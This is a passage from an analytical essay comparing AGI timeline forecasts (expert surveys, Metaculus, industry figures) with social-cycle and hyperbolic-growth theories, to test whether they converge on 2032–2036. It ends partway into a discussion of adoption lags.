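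These dates are late partly because the definition requires AI to meet the standard in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so falling short in just one would delay AGI. Suppose there were 100 such occupations, each with a 99% chance that AI had met the standard by some date. If the outcomes were independent, the probability that AI had met it in all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. The outcomes would actually be closely related, which makes the probability higher, but requiring every occupation still leads to a later date than requiring most of them.

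Because the system must also be on sale, an AI that a company used only for its own research would not count, however capable it was. And since the question concerns what the panel will agree on, the date includes however long it takes to persuade the doubters. (A footnote to the institute's own summary describes a different bar, performance above the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is harder in one respect and easier in another.)

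In a question closer to transformative AI, panellists in the same survey rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Together, that is a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have had at least as great an impact as agriculture, compared with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

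The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is a sum of averages and the second is a product of medians, and a few very high answers affect an average more than a median. But their order makes sense, because AI could transform the economy while still falling short of the best tax lawyers, or while a sceptical half of the panel refused to call it AGI. For forecasting transformative AI, the 35% therefore deserves more weight than the better-known 2050 date.

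Another pair of answers suggests that the panel expects progress to slow abruptly. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in 2030. Each increase is 1.2 doublings, but the first takes eight months and the second three to four years, so the doubling time rises from seven months to between two and a half and three years. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps few individual experts expect both. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, a much milder slowdown. Anyone who doubts such a sharp slowdown as the experts expect has a reason to put AGI earlier than they do.

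Judging by their quartiles, the experts give AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in 2032–2036. This estimate assumes a lognormal curve through their 25% and 50% dates (2039 and 2050) and is reduced by a fifth to allow for the possibility that AGI does not arrive this century. As with the AI Impacts figure, most of the probability falls after 2036.

The panel's next survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, was about risks. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The institute planned to ask about benefits next.

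### Shares of people and probabilities

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 forum post, criticises an earlier question to the same panel on grounds that apply to many AI surveys. According to the post, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of 2030, then reported that percentage as the probability of each scenario. But someone who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives no chance to a rapid majority. The AGI question of spring 2026 avoids this problem by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

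In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers, including papers that weren't peer reviewed. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These shares add up to 46.6% by October 2028 and 66% by October 2031, so the median date falls between the two, before the 2032–2036 window.

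That is far earlier than AI Impacts' respondents predicted, and the definition explains part of the difference. Cybernews asked about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. This is much easier than doing every task, as AI Impacts' definition requires, and almost a quarter of Cybernews' respondents thought AI had already achieved it.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the researchers, 52.4% said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough and 66% thought it would exist by 2031, so at least 18% must have held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may not have compared the two questions. With 103 respondents, the survey mostly shows that researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists.

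### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and earn points for accuracy once the outcome is known. It combines users' forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. Most of the "Metaculus dates" in the press come from two of its questions.

The easier one concerns the first "weakly general" AI. A single system would have to do all of the following:

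- convince judges in a modest version of the *Turing test*, in which they try to tell a machine from a person by conversation;
- score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns;
- match the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn to explore every room of the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game, from less than 100 hours of play.

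The harder question omits the word "weakly". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test with determined judges, score highly on a large collection of exam questions and on interview-level programming problems, and be able to use a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car from its instructions.

In both cases someone must also test the system and announce the result publicly. Language models passed the required SAT level years ago, but a company has little commercial reason to spend time on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The easier question could therefore resolve well after the capability exists. The harder question could remain unresolved even after AI has replaced every office worker, because AI might still be unable to build the Ferrari.

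Around 2020, Metaculus forecasters put AGI about 50 years away. By 2025 they had cut that to about five years, and Sarma and colleagues note that estimates fell even for questions that require robotics. The forecast date then moved slightly later, to about 2033 in early 2026. On 26 July 2026 the forecast was October 2032 for the harder question, with about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for the easier one, with about 1,800.

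The date for Metaculus's harder question is 18 years earlier than the median date from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, even though the experts' definition of AGI doesn't require a physical body. The Metaculus question requires more in robotics but much less in professional work, since a system can pass exams and hold a two-hour conversation without outperforming excellent accountants at their jobs. The two groups of forecasters also differ, so definitions may explain only part of the gap.

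Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong competition records, is often quoted for a median AGI date of 2041. The team published this forecast in January 2023, two months before GPT-4 came out, and defined AGI by a demanding Turing test against a highly capable person with access to experts. Some recent roundups misdate the forecast to January 2026, but it doesn't reflect the team's response to the three years of AI progress between those dates.

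### What named individuals have said

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has moved his AGI date earlier faster than almost anyone. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists three of his estimates. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, or between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. In May 2026 he suggested around 2030, or possibly sooner. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* two to three years, or 2028 to 2029. Over those ten months, the early end of his range moved about two years earlier and the late end about six.

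The Free Press Journal cautions that news outlets disagree about Hassabis's intermediate estimates, so the overall direction of change in his forecasts is more certain than the steps in between. By AGI, Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing for it by training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few humans would pass this test, so a low standard for AGI does not explain his early dates. He thinks current systems still lack important parts of intelligence, such as learning continuously from experience and reasoning consistently.

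His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has barely changed his forecast. At the end of 2011, Legg's forecast for human-level AGI was a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. In December 2025 he still gave even odds by 2028 for what he calls "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He expected AI to take some years more to match the most exceptional human achievements. His 2011 mean and 2025 median both fall before the 2032–2036 window, though the later stage could fall within it.

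Anthropic is unusual in having an official forecast. In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the company predicted "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, mathematics and engineering. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly this view. The Redwood article gives reasons to doubt the forecast.

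The best-known individual forecasts inside the window come from people who are impressed by AI but think a particular ability is missing. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. He meant AI that can do any economically valuable task at human level, except physical work. He said agents still could not remember what someone told them and build on it, and that in his experience such problems could be solved, but slowly.

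He said this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Patel had published a similar argument that June. A human employee becomes useful over months by learning from mistakes, but a language model begins each session with the same abilities. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person, in any white-collar work. He still thought AGI was more likely before about 2030 than in any later period of equal length, because he expected growth in computing power to slow after that. His median is therefore at the start of the window, and his yearly probability declines during it.

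Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and possibly much longer. A decade from then is 2034, which is sooner than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. He disagrees with the AI companies mainly about method, arguing that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need systems that learn how the physical world works.

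### Selection and incentives

People who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. On the forum page for Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader objected to the 2023 survey's 15% response rate and suspected that researchers with little concern about AI had not opened the email. Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they compared, which is reassuring about those groups, but they could not observe the opinions of people who never replied.

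The possible error is large. In the 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% average chance of HLMI by 2042. If the 90% who didn't reply would have said 20%, the average for everyone invited would be

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 20% = 23%.

Nothing shows that non-respondents were so different, and they could equally have expected HLMI sooner.

A second selection effect probably makes the AI Impacts dates too late. According to Portfolio, the people who ran the survey think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the six venues. Those researchers see new models first and tend to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical that AI progress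 could become explosive.

Open surveys tend to have the opposite problem, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to take the time to forecast AI benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one survey whose 421 participants were fairly junior and already had rather short timelines.

Company leaders' early dates reflect incentives as well as knowledge. A belief that AGI is close helps them raise money and recruit staff, and an early forecast in a policy submission makes the policy look urgent. Hassabis has acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the panel's experts expected far less progress than AI company leaders do.

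Incentives do not fully explain those dates. Hassabis ran the same company in December 2025, when he allowed up to ten years, and he had much the same reasons to sound urgent then. At least part of the six-year change since probably reflects what he has seen.

Sceptics have interests too. LeCun has left Meta to start a company that develops an alternative to language models, and the company is worth more if he is right about language models' limits. Academics who have spent their careers on other approaches would also like those approaches to prove necessary. Distant dates are also safer for a forecaster's reputation, because anyone who wrongly forecasts 2028 will soon have to explain the miss, while hardly anyone will check a forecast of 2050 for another 24 years.

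### Which dates fall in the window today

| | Forecaster and event | Stated | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2032** | Anthropic, powerful AI | March 2025 | late 2026 or early 2027 |
| | Legg, minimal AGI | December 2025 | 2028 |
| | Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| | Hassabis, AGI | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| | Cybernews respondents, AGI | October 2026 | between late 2028 and 2031 |
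| **2032–2036** | Patel, AI that learns on the job | June 2025 | 2032 |
| | Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| | Karpathy, AGI | October 2025 | about 2035 |
| **After 2036** | Samotsvety, AGI | January 2023 | 2041 |
| | AI Impacts respondents, HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
| | Superforecasters, AGI | spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| | Expert panel, AGI | spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
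| | AI Impacts respondents, full automation of labour | December 2024 | 2098 |

LeCun's range of several years to a decade or more starts before the window and continues past it. Of the three forecasts inside the window, only Metaculus's was made in 2026, and its date is in the window's first year, 2032. In December 2025 Hassabis gave a range centred on 2033, but he has since moved to the group above. The average of his new date and the researchers' HLMI date is about 2035, near the middle of the window, but neither he nor the typical researcher in that survey expects AGI or HLMI then.

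## Social cycles and growth curves said to reach a turning point in the 2030s

The claim that social and technological timelines converge in 2032–2036 also depends on society reaching a separate turning point in those years. Some writers identify cycles in economic or political history and extend them to predict the next crisis. Others fit a curve to the long-run growth of population, output or technology and find the year when the curve becomes infinite. Most of these theories were first developed to explain history rather than to forecast AI, and their dates range from 2020 to the early 22nd century.

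### A sixth Kondratieff wave

A *Kondratieff wave* is a proposed economic cycle of 50 to 60 years, in which a few decades of strong growth give way to a few of weak growth. The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratieff studied these waves systematically in the 1920s. He observed that more important inventions than usual appear in the weak half of a wave, but businesses mostly start using them on a large scale when the next upswing begins. Later writers, following the economist Joseph Schumpeter, linked each wave to a new group of technologies. Several expect a sixth wave to begin in the 2020s or 2030s.

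Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2017), in *Forthcoming Kondratieff wave, Cybernetic Revolution, and global ageing*, combine these waves with their own theory that history contains three "production revolutions": the agrarian, the industrial and the *Cybernetic Revolution*, which began in the 1950s. They divide each revolution into three phases. New technologies first appear in crude form, then spread and improve during a long middle phase with fewer fundamental inventions, and finally mature in a second burst of invention.

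The middle phase of the Cybernetic Revolution began in the 1990s. The last phase should begin in the 2030s or 2040s and continue until the 2060s or 2070s, and the sixth Kondratieff wave would merge with it. People would then come to rely on self-regulating systems, which respond to their surroundings with little or no human help.

Grinin and colleagues expect the first breakthrough in medicine because ageing populations, with more old people and fewer workers, create a large market for anything that keeps people healthy. Medicine can also draw on biotechnology, nanotechnology, robotics and computing. They compare medicine to cotton, the narrow industry where machine production took off before spreading to others. They expect the first results in the 2030s and 2040s, and common use two or three decades later.

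In the political part of the theory, the group argues that technologies this important cannot spread until developing countries have come closer to the level of developed ones and political institutions have caught up with the economy. In 2017 the group expected "serious and painful changes" over the next 10 to 15 years, or until about 2027–2032. *The Cybernetic Revolution* (Harper, 2026), a review of the group's 2024 book, likewise describes a transition that will require economic, political and social reorganisation and may not be smooth.

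If this is right, political upheaval would clear the way for technological breakthrough, so the two would come close together. That is a better argument for convergence than two dates that happen to match, but it depends on the theory's dates being right.

### How the theory arrives at the 2030s

The 2034 date comes from two calculations, one based on the waves and one on the phases. It doesn't come from ageing, since the share of old people in the world rises gradually for decades, without a notable change in 2034.

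The 2017 article dates the start of the first four upswings to 1787, 1849, 1895 and the late 1940s, and the end of the fourth wave to the early 1980s, so the four waves lasted about 62, 46, 52 and 35 years. The sixth wave would start around 2017 if the fifth were as short as the shortest of these, and around 2044 if it were as long as the longest. The 2032–2036 window is near the middle of this range, but the range spans about 27 years.

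The second calculation assumes that the phases of every production system have roughly the same proportions. A production system here means a whole way of making a living, such as farming and crafts, and the revolution that starts it takes up the first three of its six phases. The durations of the first two phases are:

| Production system | First phase | Second phase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 10,000 years | 8,000 years | 0.80 |
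| Farming and crafts | 2,700 years | 2,300 years | 0.85 |
| Trade and industry | 170 years | 130 years | 0.76 |

The present system's first phase began in 1955 and ended between 1995 and 2000, so it lasted 40 to 45 years. Multiplying that length by these ratios gives a second phase of about 31 to 38 years, so the final phase of the revolution should start between about 2026 and 2038. The published estimate of 2030 to 2040 is roughly the same range, rounded.

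This calculation is very sensitive to where the first phase ends. If it ended with the smartphone in 2007 instead of in the late 1990s, the first phase would have lasted 52 years, the second would last about 0.8 × 52 ≈ 42 years, and the breakthrough would move to 2049. The theory does not clearly rule out that choice. The ratios also come from only three cases, one of which requires dating stages of the Stone Age to within a few thousand years.

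A more basic objection is that most mainstream economists deny that Kondratieff waves exist. Grinin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they list several statistical studies that found no waves in production figures. Their own test, on world output from 1870 to 2007, did find waves at the 5% significance level. But those 137 years have room for fewer than three waves of 50 to 60 years. They also include two world wars and the Great Depression, which would produce a deep trough followed by a long recovery even if economies had no long cycles.

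Patents provide some evidence for the choice of medicine. Between 1985 and 2014, applications in medical technology, pharmaceuticals and biotechnology grew faster than applications overall, and in East Asia they grew faster than those in computing. This growth shows where companies were doing more research, but it is little help in predicting when the research will lead to a breakthrough. The figures also end before the AI boom.

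### The part AI plays in it

AI plays a small part in the 2017 version. Grinin and colleagues count it as one of many kinds of self-regulating system, alongside artificial organs with built-in sensors and engineered antibodies that would act as an artificial immune system. They list information technology and robotics among the leading technologies, but treat medicine as the field that connects them all.

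Seven years later, after the release of ChatGPT, two of the three authors returned to the subject with a new co-author in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence* (Grinin, Grinin and Grinin, 2024). They call it unclear whether the new language models are a revolution or just another leap in information technology, of which there have been a dozen. They insist that AI will always remain a tool and never become an independent actor. They reject predictions that it will replace 30–50% of jobs by 2030, and consider even a 1% addition to world output over ten years optimistic. Some of their dates overlap with 2032–2036. They expect ChatGPT to begin actively replacing people in intellectual work such as writing within 5 to 15 years, and language models to advance within 10 to 20 years beyond what people can now imagine.

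These are forecasts of useful assistants, not of AGI. The final phase of the Cybernetic Revolution might still count as a transformation under Open Philanthropy's rough definition, since in the theory the whole revolution ranks with the agrarian and industrial ones, but AI would be only one of its causes. Citing the theory as support for transformative AI in the 2030s therefore keeps its date but changes what it predicts.

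Events may soon test the theory, which describes the 1990s to the 2030s as a period when older inventions spread and improve. If AI automates most research before 2030, the theory will have been wrong about the leading sector and its date will have been too late. If AI improves only gradually while medicine surges in the late 2030s, the theory will look much better than it does now. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't single out 2032–2036. If the start date is equally likely to fall in any year of the 2030s and 2040s, it has a one-in-four chance of falling in that window.

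### Strauss and Howe's generational cycle

The American writers William Strauss and Neil Howe proposed a social cycle of 80 to 100 years, about the length of a long life. They divided it into four "turnings" of 20 to 25 years each. In the High, institutions are strong and people conform. In the Awakening, people rebel in the name of the individual, and in the Unraveling, trust in institutions collapses. The fourth turning is the Crisis, when a threat to the nation's survival forces people to cooperate and build new institutions. The last Crisis ran from the crash of 1929 to the end of the Second World War.

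The cycle is supposed to come from how generations succeed each other. In a 2023 podcast, The Jim Rutt Show's *Neil Howe on the Fourth Turning*, Howe says that the same event affects people differently depending on their age. In a war, children learn to keep out of danger while young adults have to organise and fight, and both groups carry those lessons for life. In his account, parents then correct for what they disliked in their own upbringing, so types of generation follow one another in a fixed order. In the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's (2026) summary of Howe's scheme, a new order after the present crisis would come mainly from Millennials, with Generation X as its pragmatic managers.

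Howe dates the start of the present Crisis to the financial crash of 2008. In *The Fourth Turning*, an Art of Manliness podcast about his 2023 book, the host asked whether the Crisis would reach its climax around 2030. Howe replied, "Something like that", and said it would most likely come right around the end of the decade. He also warned that he was predicting tides, not individual waves. SuperSummary's study guide to the book, *The Fourth Turning Is Here*, puts the resolution at around 2033, followed by a new High lasting until the mid-2050s. The climax is expected shortly before the 2032–2036 window, so only the resolution falls inside it.

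These dates are later than the ones Strauss and Howe gave in 1997:

| | 1997 book | 2023 book and interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis begins | about 2005 | 2008 |
| Climax | about 2020 | about 2030 |
| Resolution | about 2026 | about 2033 |

Howe counts the first row as a success. He told Lichtenberg (2023), in *The creator of ‘generational research’*, that 2007–2008 was "very close to what we predicted". It was close, and the financial crisis was a major event. However, other starting points would probably also have fit the theory. Howe treats the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a "precursor" to the Crisis, but they could have counted as its beginning if the country had stayed mobilised.

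The other two rows are less impressive. The start moved three years later and the climax ten, so the expected gap between them grew from 15 years to 22. *The Fourth Turning Is Here* (2023), a self-published blog review, attributes the later dates to Howe's view that the cycle became shorter over the centuries and has now lengthened again. By Howe's own dating, the climax of the previous Crisis came in June 1944, 15 years after the crash of 1929. The same gap after 2008 would have put the new climax in 2023.

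Earlier crises don't narrow the date much either. The Civil War crisis lasted about five years, and the one that began in the American colonies in 1675 lasted 25 years or more. Counting from 2008, the present crisis would end somewhere between 2013 and the mid-2030s. Howe concedes that he has few past cases to generalise from, and he calls the Civil War cycle, which lacks one of the four types of generation, an anomaly.

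Academic historians have mostly been dismissive. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that many of them considered the 1997 book about as scientific as astrology, and Michael Lind's original review in the same newspaper compared its predictions to fortune cookies. The complaint about vagueness is justified, because Howe allows the climax to be a civil conflict or a foreign war and to end in triumph or disaster. When the host of The Jim Rutt Show asked for the chance that internal political violence would kill 330,000 Americans within 20 years, Howe said it was below 50% but significant, which is similar to what someone who had never heard of the cycle might have said.

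The theory's more specific claims don't fit the history well. Howe says that every total war in Anglo-American history over the past six centuries took place in a fourth turning, but he classes the First World War as a precursor in an Unraveling. It is hard to call that war anything but total, since Britain introduced conscription, turned much of its industry over to the war and lost more than 700,000 soldiers. The High he places after the Civil War is also an odd fit because it includes the financial panic of 1873, the depression that followed, the violent railway strikes of 1877 and the collapse of Reconstruction in the South.

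People's formative years may still shape their politics, and experiences can differ between generations without recurring every 80 years. The dates also don't depend on AI. SuperSummary lists three likely triggers from the book: another financial crash, a civil war and a war between great powers.

### Turchin's forecast for 2020

Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to the mathematical study of history, made a more testable prediction. In a 2010 letter to the journal *Nature*, he forecast growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the coming decade. His *structural-demographic theory*, which builds on work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone, explains unrest through pressures that accumulate over decades. He combines three of them in an index of political stress:

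stress = popular discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state.

Popular discontent rises when wages fall behind output per person, and when more of the population lives in cities and is in its twenties, since young people in cities are easier to mobilise. Competition among elites rises when the number of wealthy or highly educated people grows faster than the number of powerful positions, because more of them then fail to get one and turn against the system. The state weakens as its debt grows and the public stops trusting it.

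Because the index multiplies its three factors, moderate increases in each can produce a large increase in stress. If each factor rises by half, stress rises to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times its old level. A state with solid finances and a united elite can survive much popular anger, because the other two factors are low and keep the index low.

Turchin also chose 2020 because political violence in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, which suggested a cycle of about 50 years in addition to the slower pressures.

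In 2020 Turchin and Korotayev, the co-author of the Cybernetic Revolution theory, checked the forecast against an international archive of political events. They found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased sharply during the decade in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. Turchin's record is better than Howe's because he published the forecast in advance, said which variables it depended on and didn't later change the decade he named.

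One successful forecast is limited evidence, and the forecasters judged its accuracy themselves. Unrest might also have increased for reasons outside the model. For example, social media made protests easier to organise, and would have done so even in countries with very different wages and elites.

The theory's predicted turning point was 2020, and its 50-year cycle puts the next peak around 2070, so it does not predict one in 2032–2036. Politics could stay unstable into the 2030s if wages, elite competition and public debt don't improve. But instability that starts in the 2010s and lasts for decades would overlap with almost any forecast date for transformative AI.

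### Curves that become infinite

Growth curves give a date in a different way. In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity increases by the same percentage every year. It becomes enormous but never infinite. Now suppose that the percentage itself rises in proportion to the size already reached, so that total growth is proportional to the square of the size:

dN/dt = N² / C,

where N is the size and C is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, 1/C, every year. It must therefore reach zero on a definite date, t₀, and

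N = C / (t₀ − t).

This curve is a hyperbola. Its yearly growth rate is 1/(t₀ − t), so it grows about 1% a year when t₀ is a century away and about 10% a year when t₀ is ten years away. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into the time before t₀. Writers on the subject call t₀ a *singularity*.

Human population could plausibly have followed such a curve for a long time, because more people have more ideas for improving technology, and better technology lets the land support more people, who then have still more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer developed this argument in 1993 and found that it fitted population growth over most of human history.

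In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the best-known calculation of this kind in *Science*. They fitted a curve very close to the hyperbola above to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. It became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Their formula and the actual population, in billions, compare as follows:

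| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

The actual population stayed slightly ahead of the formula for more than thirty years, so the forecast still looked accurate in 1990. But growth had peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, and it has since fallen below 1%. The average woman had about five children then and has a little over two now. People in richer and better-educated societies chose smaller families, which broke the link between better technology and a larger population.

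The failure appeared in the yearly rate almost at once but stayed hidden in the total for decades, because the total reflects all past growth. A curve that has fitted two thousand years of data can therefore stop fitting new data within a few years of publication.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman revived the method in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He used the total output of the world economy instead of population, with estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He also added random shocks, so his model produces a range of dates rather than a single one. Its median year for infinite output was 2047.

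His curve is slightly different from von Foerster's, because the growth rate rises with a power of output, Y^B, where B is about 0.55. Leaving the shocks aside, the time remaining until infinity is then

1 / (B × current growth rate).

When his data ended in 2019, the projected infinity in 2047 was 28 years away, which implies growth of 1/(0.55 × 28) ≈ 6.5% a year. The world economy was actually growing about half as fast, at about 3%. With that rate in the formula, infinity is about 61 years away, around 2080. Von Foerster's formula had similarly overshot by 2019, predicting far more people than existed.

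Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over long periods than recent steady growth suggests. He didn't believe that output would become infinite, and noted that explosive growth could turn into a collapse if it destroyed the resources it relied on.

AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers. Greater wealth no longer leads to more people, but it can still produce more chips. If AI can do research, as in Davidson's model of automated research, more output again leads to more researchers, and growth could once more accelerate as the economy gets larger. The date of the explosion would then depend on when AI becomes able to do research. Roodman's curve can't predict that date, because growth returns to the curve only if such AI arrives. At most, the long history of accelerating growth makes a future acceleration easier to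 believe.

### Singularities from lists of milestones

A third group of curves concerns the pace of change itself. Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, count how often technology has passed from one phase to the next over the past 40,000 years. A hyperbola describes the resulting rate almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would be an exact fit. It becomes infinite in the early 22nd century. (This is an expanded version of an article in a technology journal, and it appeared in an almanac series that two of its authors have edited.)

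They treat the singularity as a sign that the old pattern is running out, not as a forecast of infinitely fast progress. They predict a powerful acceleration after the 2030s, followed by a slowdown late in the century. They attribute both to ageing, which at first creates demand for new technology but eventually slows innovation as society grows older.

Korotayev has also found much earlier singularity dates. In a 2018 analysis, he fitted hyperbolas to two lists of milestones in the evolution of complexity. The list that Ray Kurzweil used in *The Singularity Is Near* starts with the origin of the galaxy and gave 2029. The other, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, starts with the origin of life and gave 2027.

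The dates that these methods produce are far apart:

| Fitted to | Source | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|
| World population | von Foerster, 1960 | November 2026 |
| Milestones of evolution | Korotayev, 2018 | 2027 and 2029 |
| World output | Roodman, 2020 | 2047 (median) |
| Phases of technology | Grinin and colleagues | early 22nd century |

None of them falls in 2032–2036.

The excellent fits are also less remarkable than they look. In a made-up list of milestones in the years 450, 1250, 1650, 1850, 1950 and 2000, the gaps are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years. If the gaps keep halving, the remaining ones add up to 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … = 50 years, which puts the singularity in 2050. At every milestone after the first, the time left until 2050 equals the gap just before it. The rate of milestones, one divided by the gap, is therefore exactly 1/(2050 − t), so a hyperbola fits perfectly.

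People can make such a list without intending to, because they know recent history in more detail and find more in it that seems important. The gaps between the events they choose therefore shrink toward their own time. Someone who drew up a similar list in 1900, with a last gap of 50 years, would have predicted a singularity in 1950. A high R² shows that the gaps on the list shrink regularly, but not that an independent observer would have chosen the same events. Panov and Kurzweil worked separately, which partly answers this objection, but they could still have shared the habit of finding their own century unusually eventful.

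### Who connects these dates to AI

The clearest case in the academic literature is *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity*, a 2025 paper by Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev in a journal of the Russian Academy of Sciences. They put the probability of AGI by 2027–2029 close to one, because those years "surprisingly coincide" with the dates of the evolutionary singularity. They expect 15 to 20 years of upheaval to follow, during which humanity could take one of several paths.

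Their argument links a growth curve to AI, but the date it gives is before 2032. The upheaval would last until sometime between 2042 and 2049, so it would include 2032–2036 without making those years special.

The coincidence is also poor evidence that AGI is nearly certain. The milestone curve would support a forecast of AGI only if there were some reason to expect its singularity to be AGI rather than something else, or nothing. In 2018 Korotayev himself had read the same dates in almost the opposite way, arguing that there was no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration near 2029 and that the singularity more probably marked the point after which the pace of change would begin to slow. Since the dates fit either reading, they don't favour an explosion over a slowdown.

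The other theories have no link to AI unless someone else adds one. The Grinins and Korotayev forecast a technological turning point in the 2030s and 2040s, but one centred on medicine. Howe expects a political resolution around 2033, and Turchin describes an outbreak of unrest that has already begun. A writer who wants a social date to match an AI forecast for 2034 can choose among these theories and leave out the ones that don't fit. With enough cycles to choose from, some will match by chance.

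## From capability to social change

A social cycle that runs on its own schedule can coincide with the arrival of transformative AI only by chance. But AI could cause the social turning point, because businesses, governments and households change how they work once they adopt a new capability. The two dates would then be linked, but separated by an *adoption lag*, the time between a capability first existing and its measurable effect on the economy or society.

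Suppose that AI able to do most office work first exists in 2029. If the lag is 2 years, society changes measurably in 2031, just before the window. A lag of 5 years gives 2034, and a lag of 15 years gives 2044. Only some lags put the social change in 2032–2036, and which ones do depends on when the capability arrives:

| Capability first exists | Lag that puts social change in the window |
|---|---|
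| 2027 | 5 to 9 years |
| 2029 | 3 to 7 years |
| 2032 | 0 to 4 years |
| 2035 | 0 or 1 year |
| after 2036 | none |

The capability and the social change can both fall in 2032–2036 only if the social change follows within four years. A four-year lag fits only if the capability arrives in 2032.

### How long electric motors took

Economists who expect a long lag usually point to electricity. Edison's company opened its first generating stations in the early 1880s. At the turn of the century, only 3% of American homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Electricity needed roughly two more decades to reach half of factory power, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), who studied the delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity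 by the late 1980s. Devine (1983) put the electric share of factory power at about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor did not give factory owners the full benefit of electricity. As Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains, steam-powered machines had to stand along a central shaft that turned them all. With a small motor in each machine, owners could arrange the machines in the order materials moved through the factory, but they first had to redesign the building and most of the equipment. Productivity growth in American manufacturing sped up markedly only after the First World War. New management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s also help explain that timing.

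The lag depends on where one starts counting. Electric motors took about 36 years to go from their first use in a factory to supplying half of factory power, but only about 20 years to go from a 5% share to half. Generative AI may be near 5%. In a talk at the World Bank, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimated that Americans used it for 0.5–3.5% of their working hours. If AI took another two decades to reach half, that would be in the mid-2040s, about ten years after the 2032–2036 window.

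This comparison favors AI in one respect, since an hour spent using a chatbot is not an hour of work that AI has taken over. It works against AI in another. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet, and that a capable enough AI could help with its own adoption. People could start using ChatGPT, for example, without building anything first.

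### The case for decades

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known case for a long lag. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the World Bank talk about their 2025 essay of the same name, divides the path from invention to social effect into four stages and lists what slows each one:

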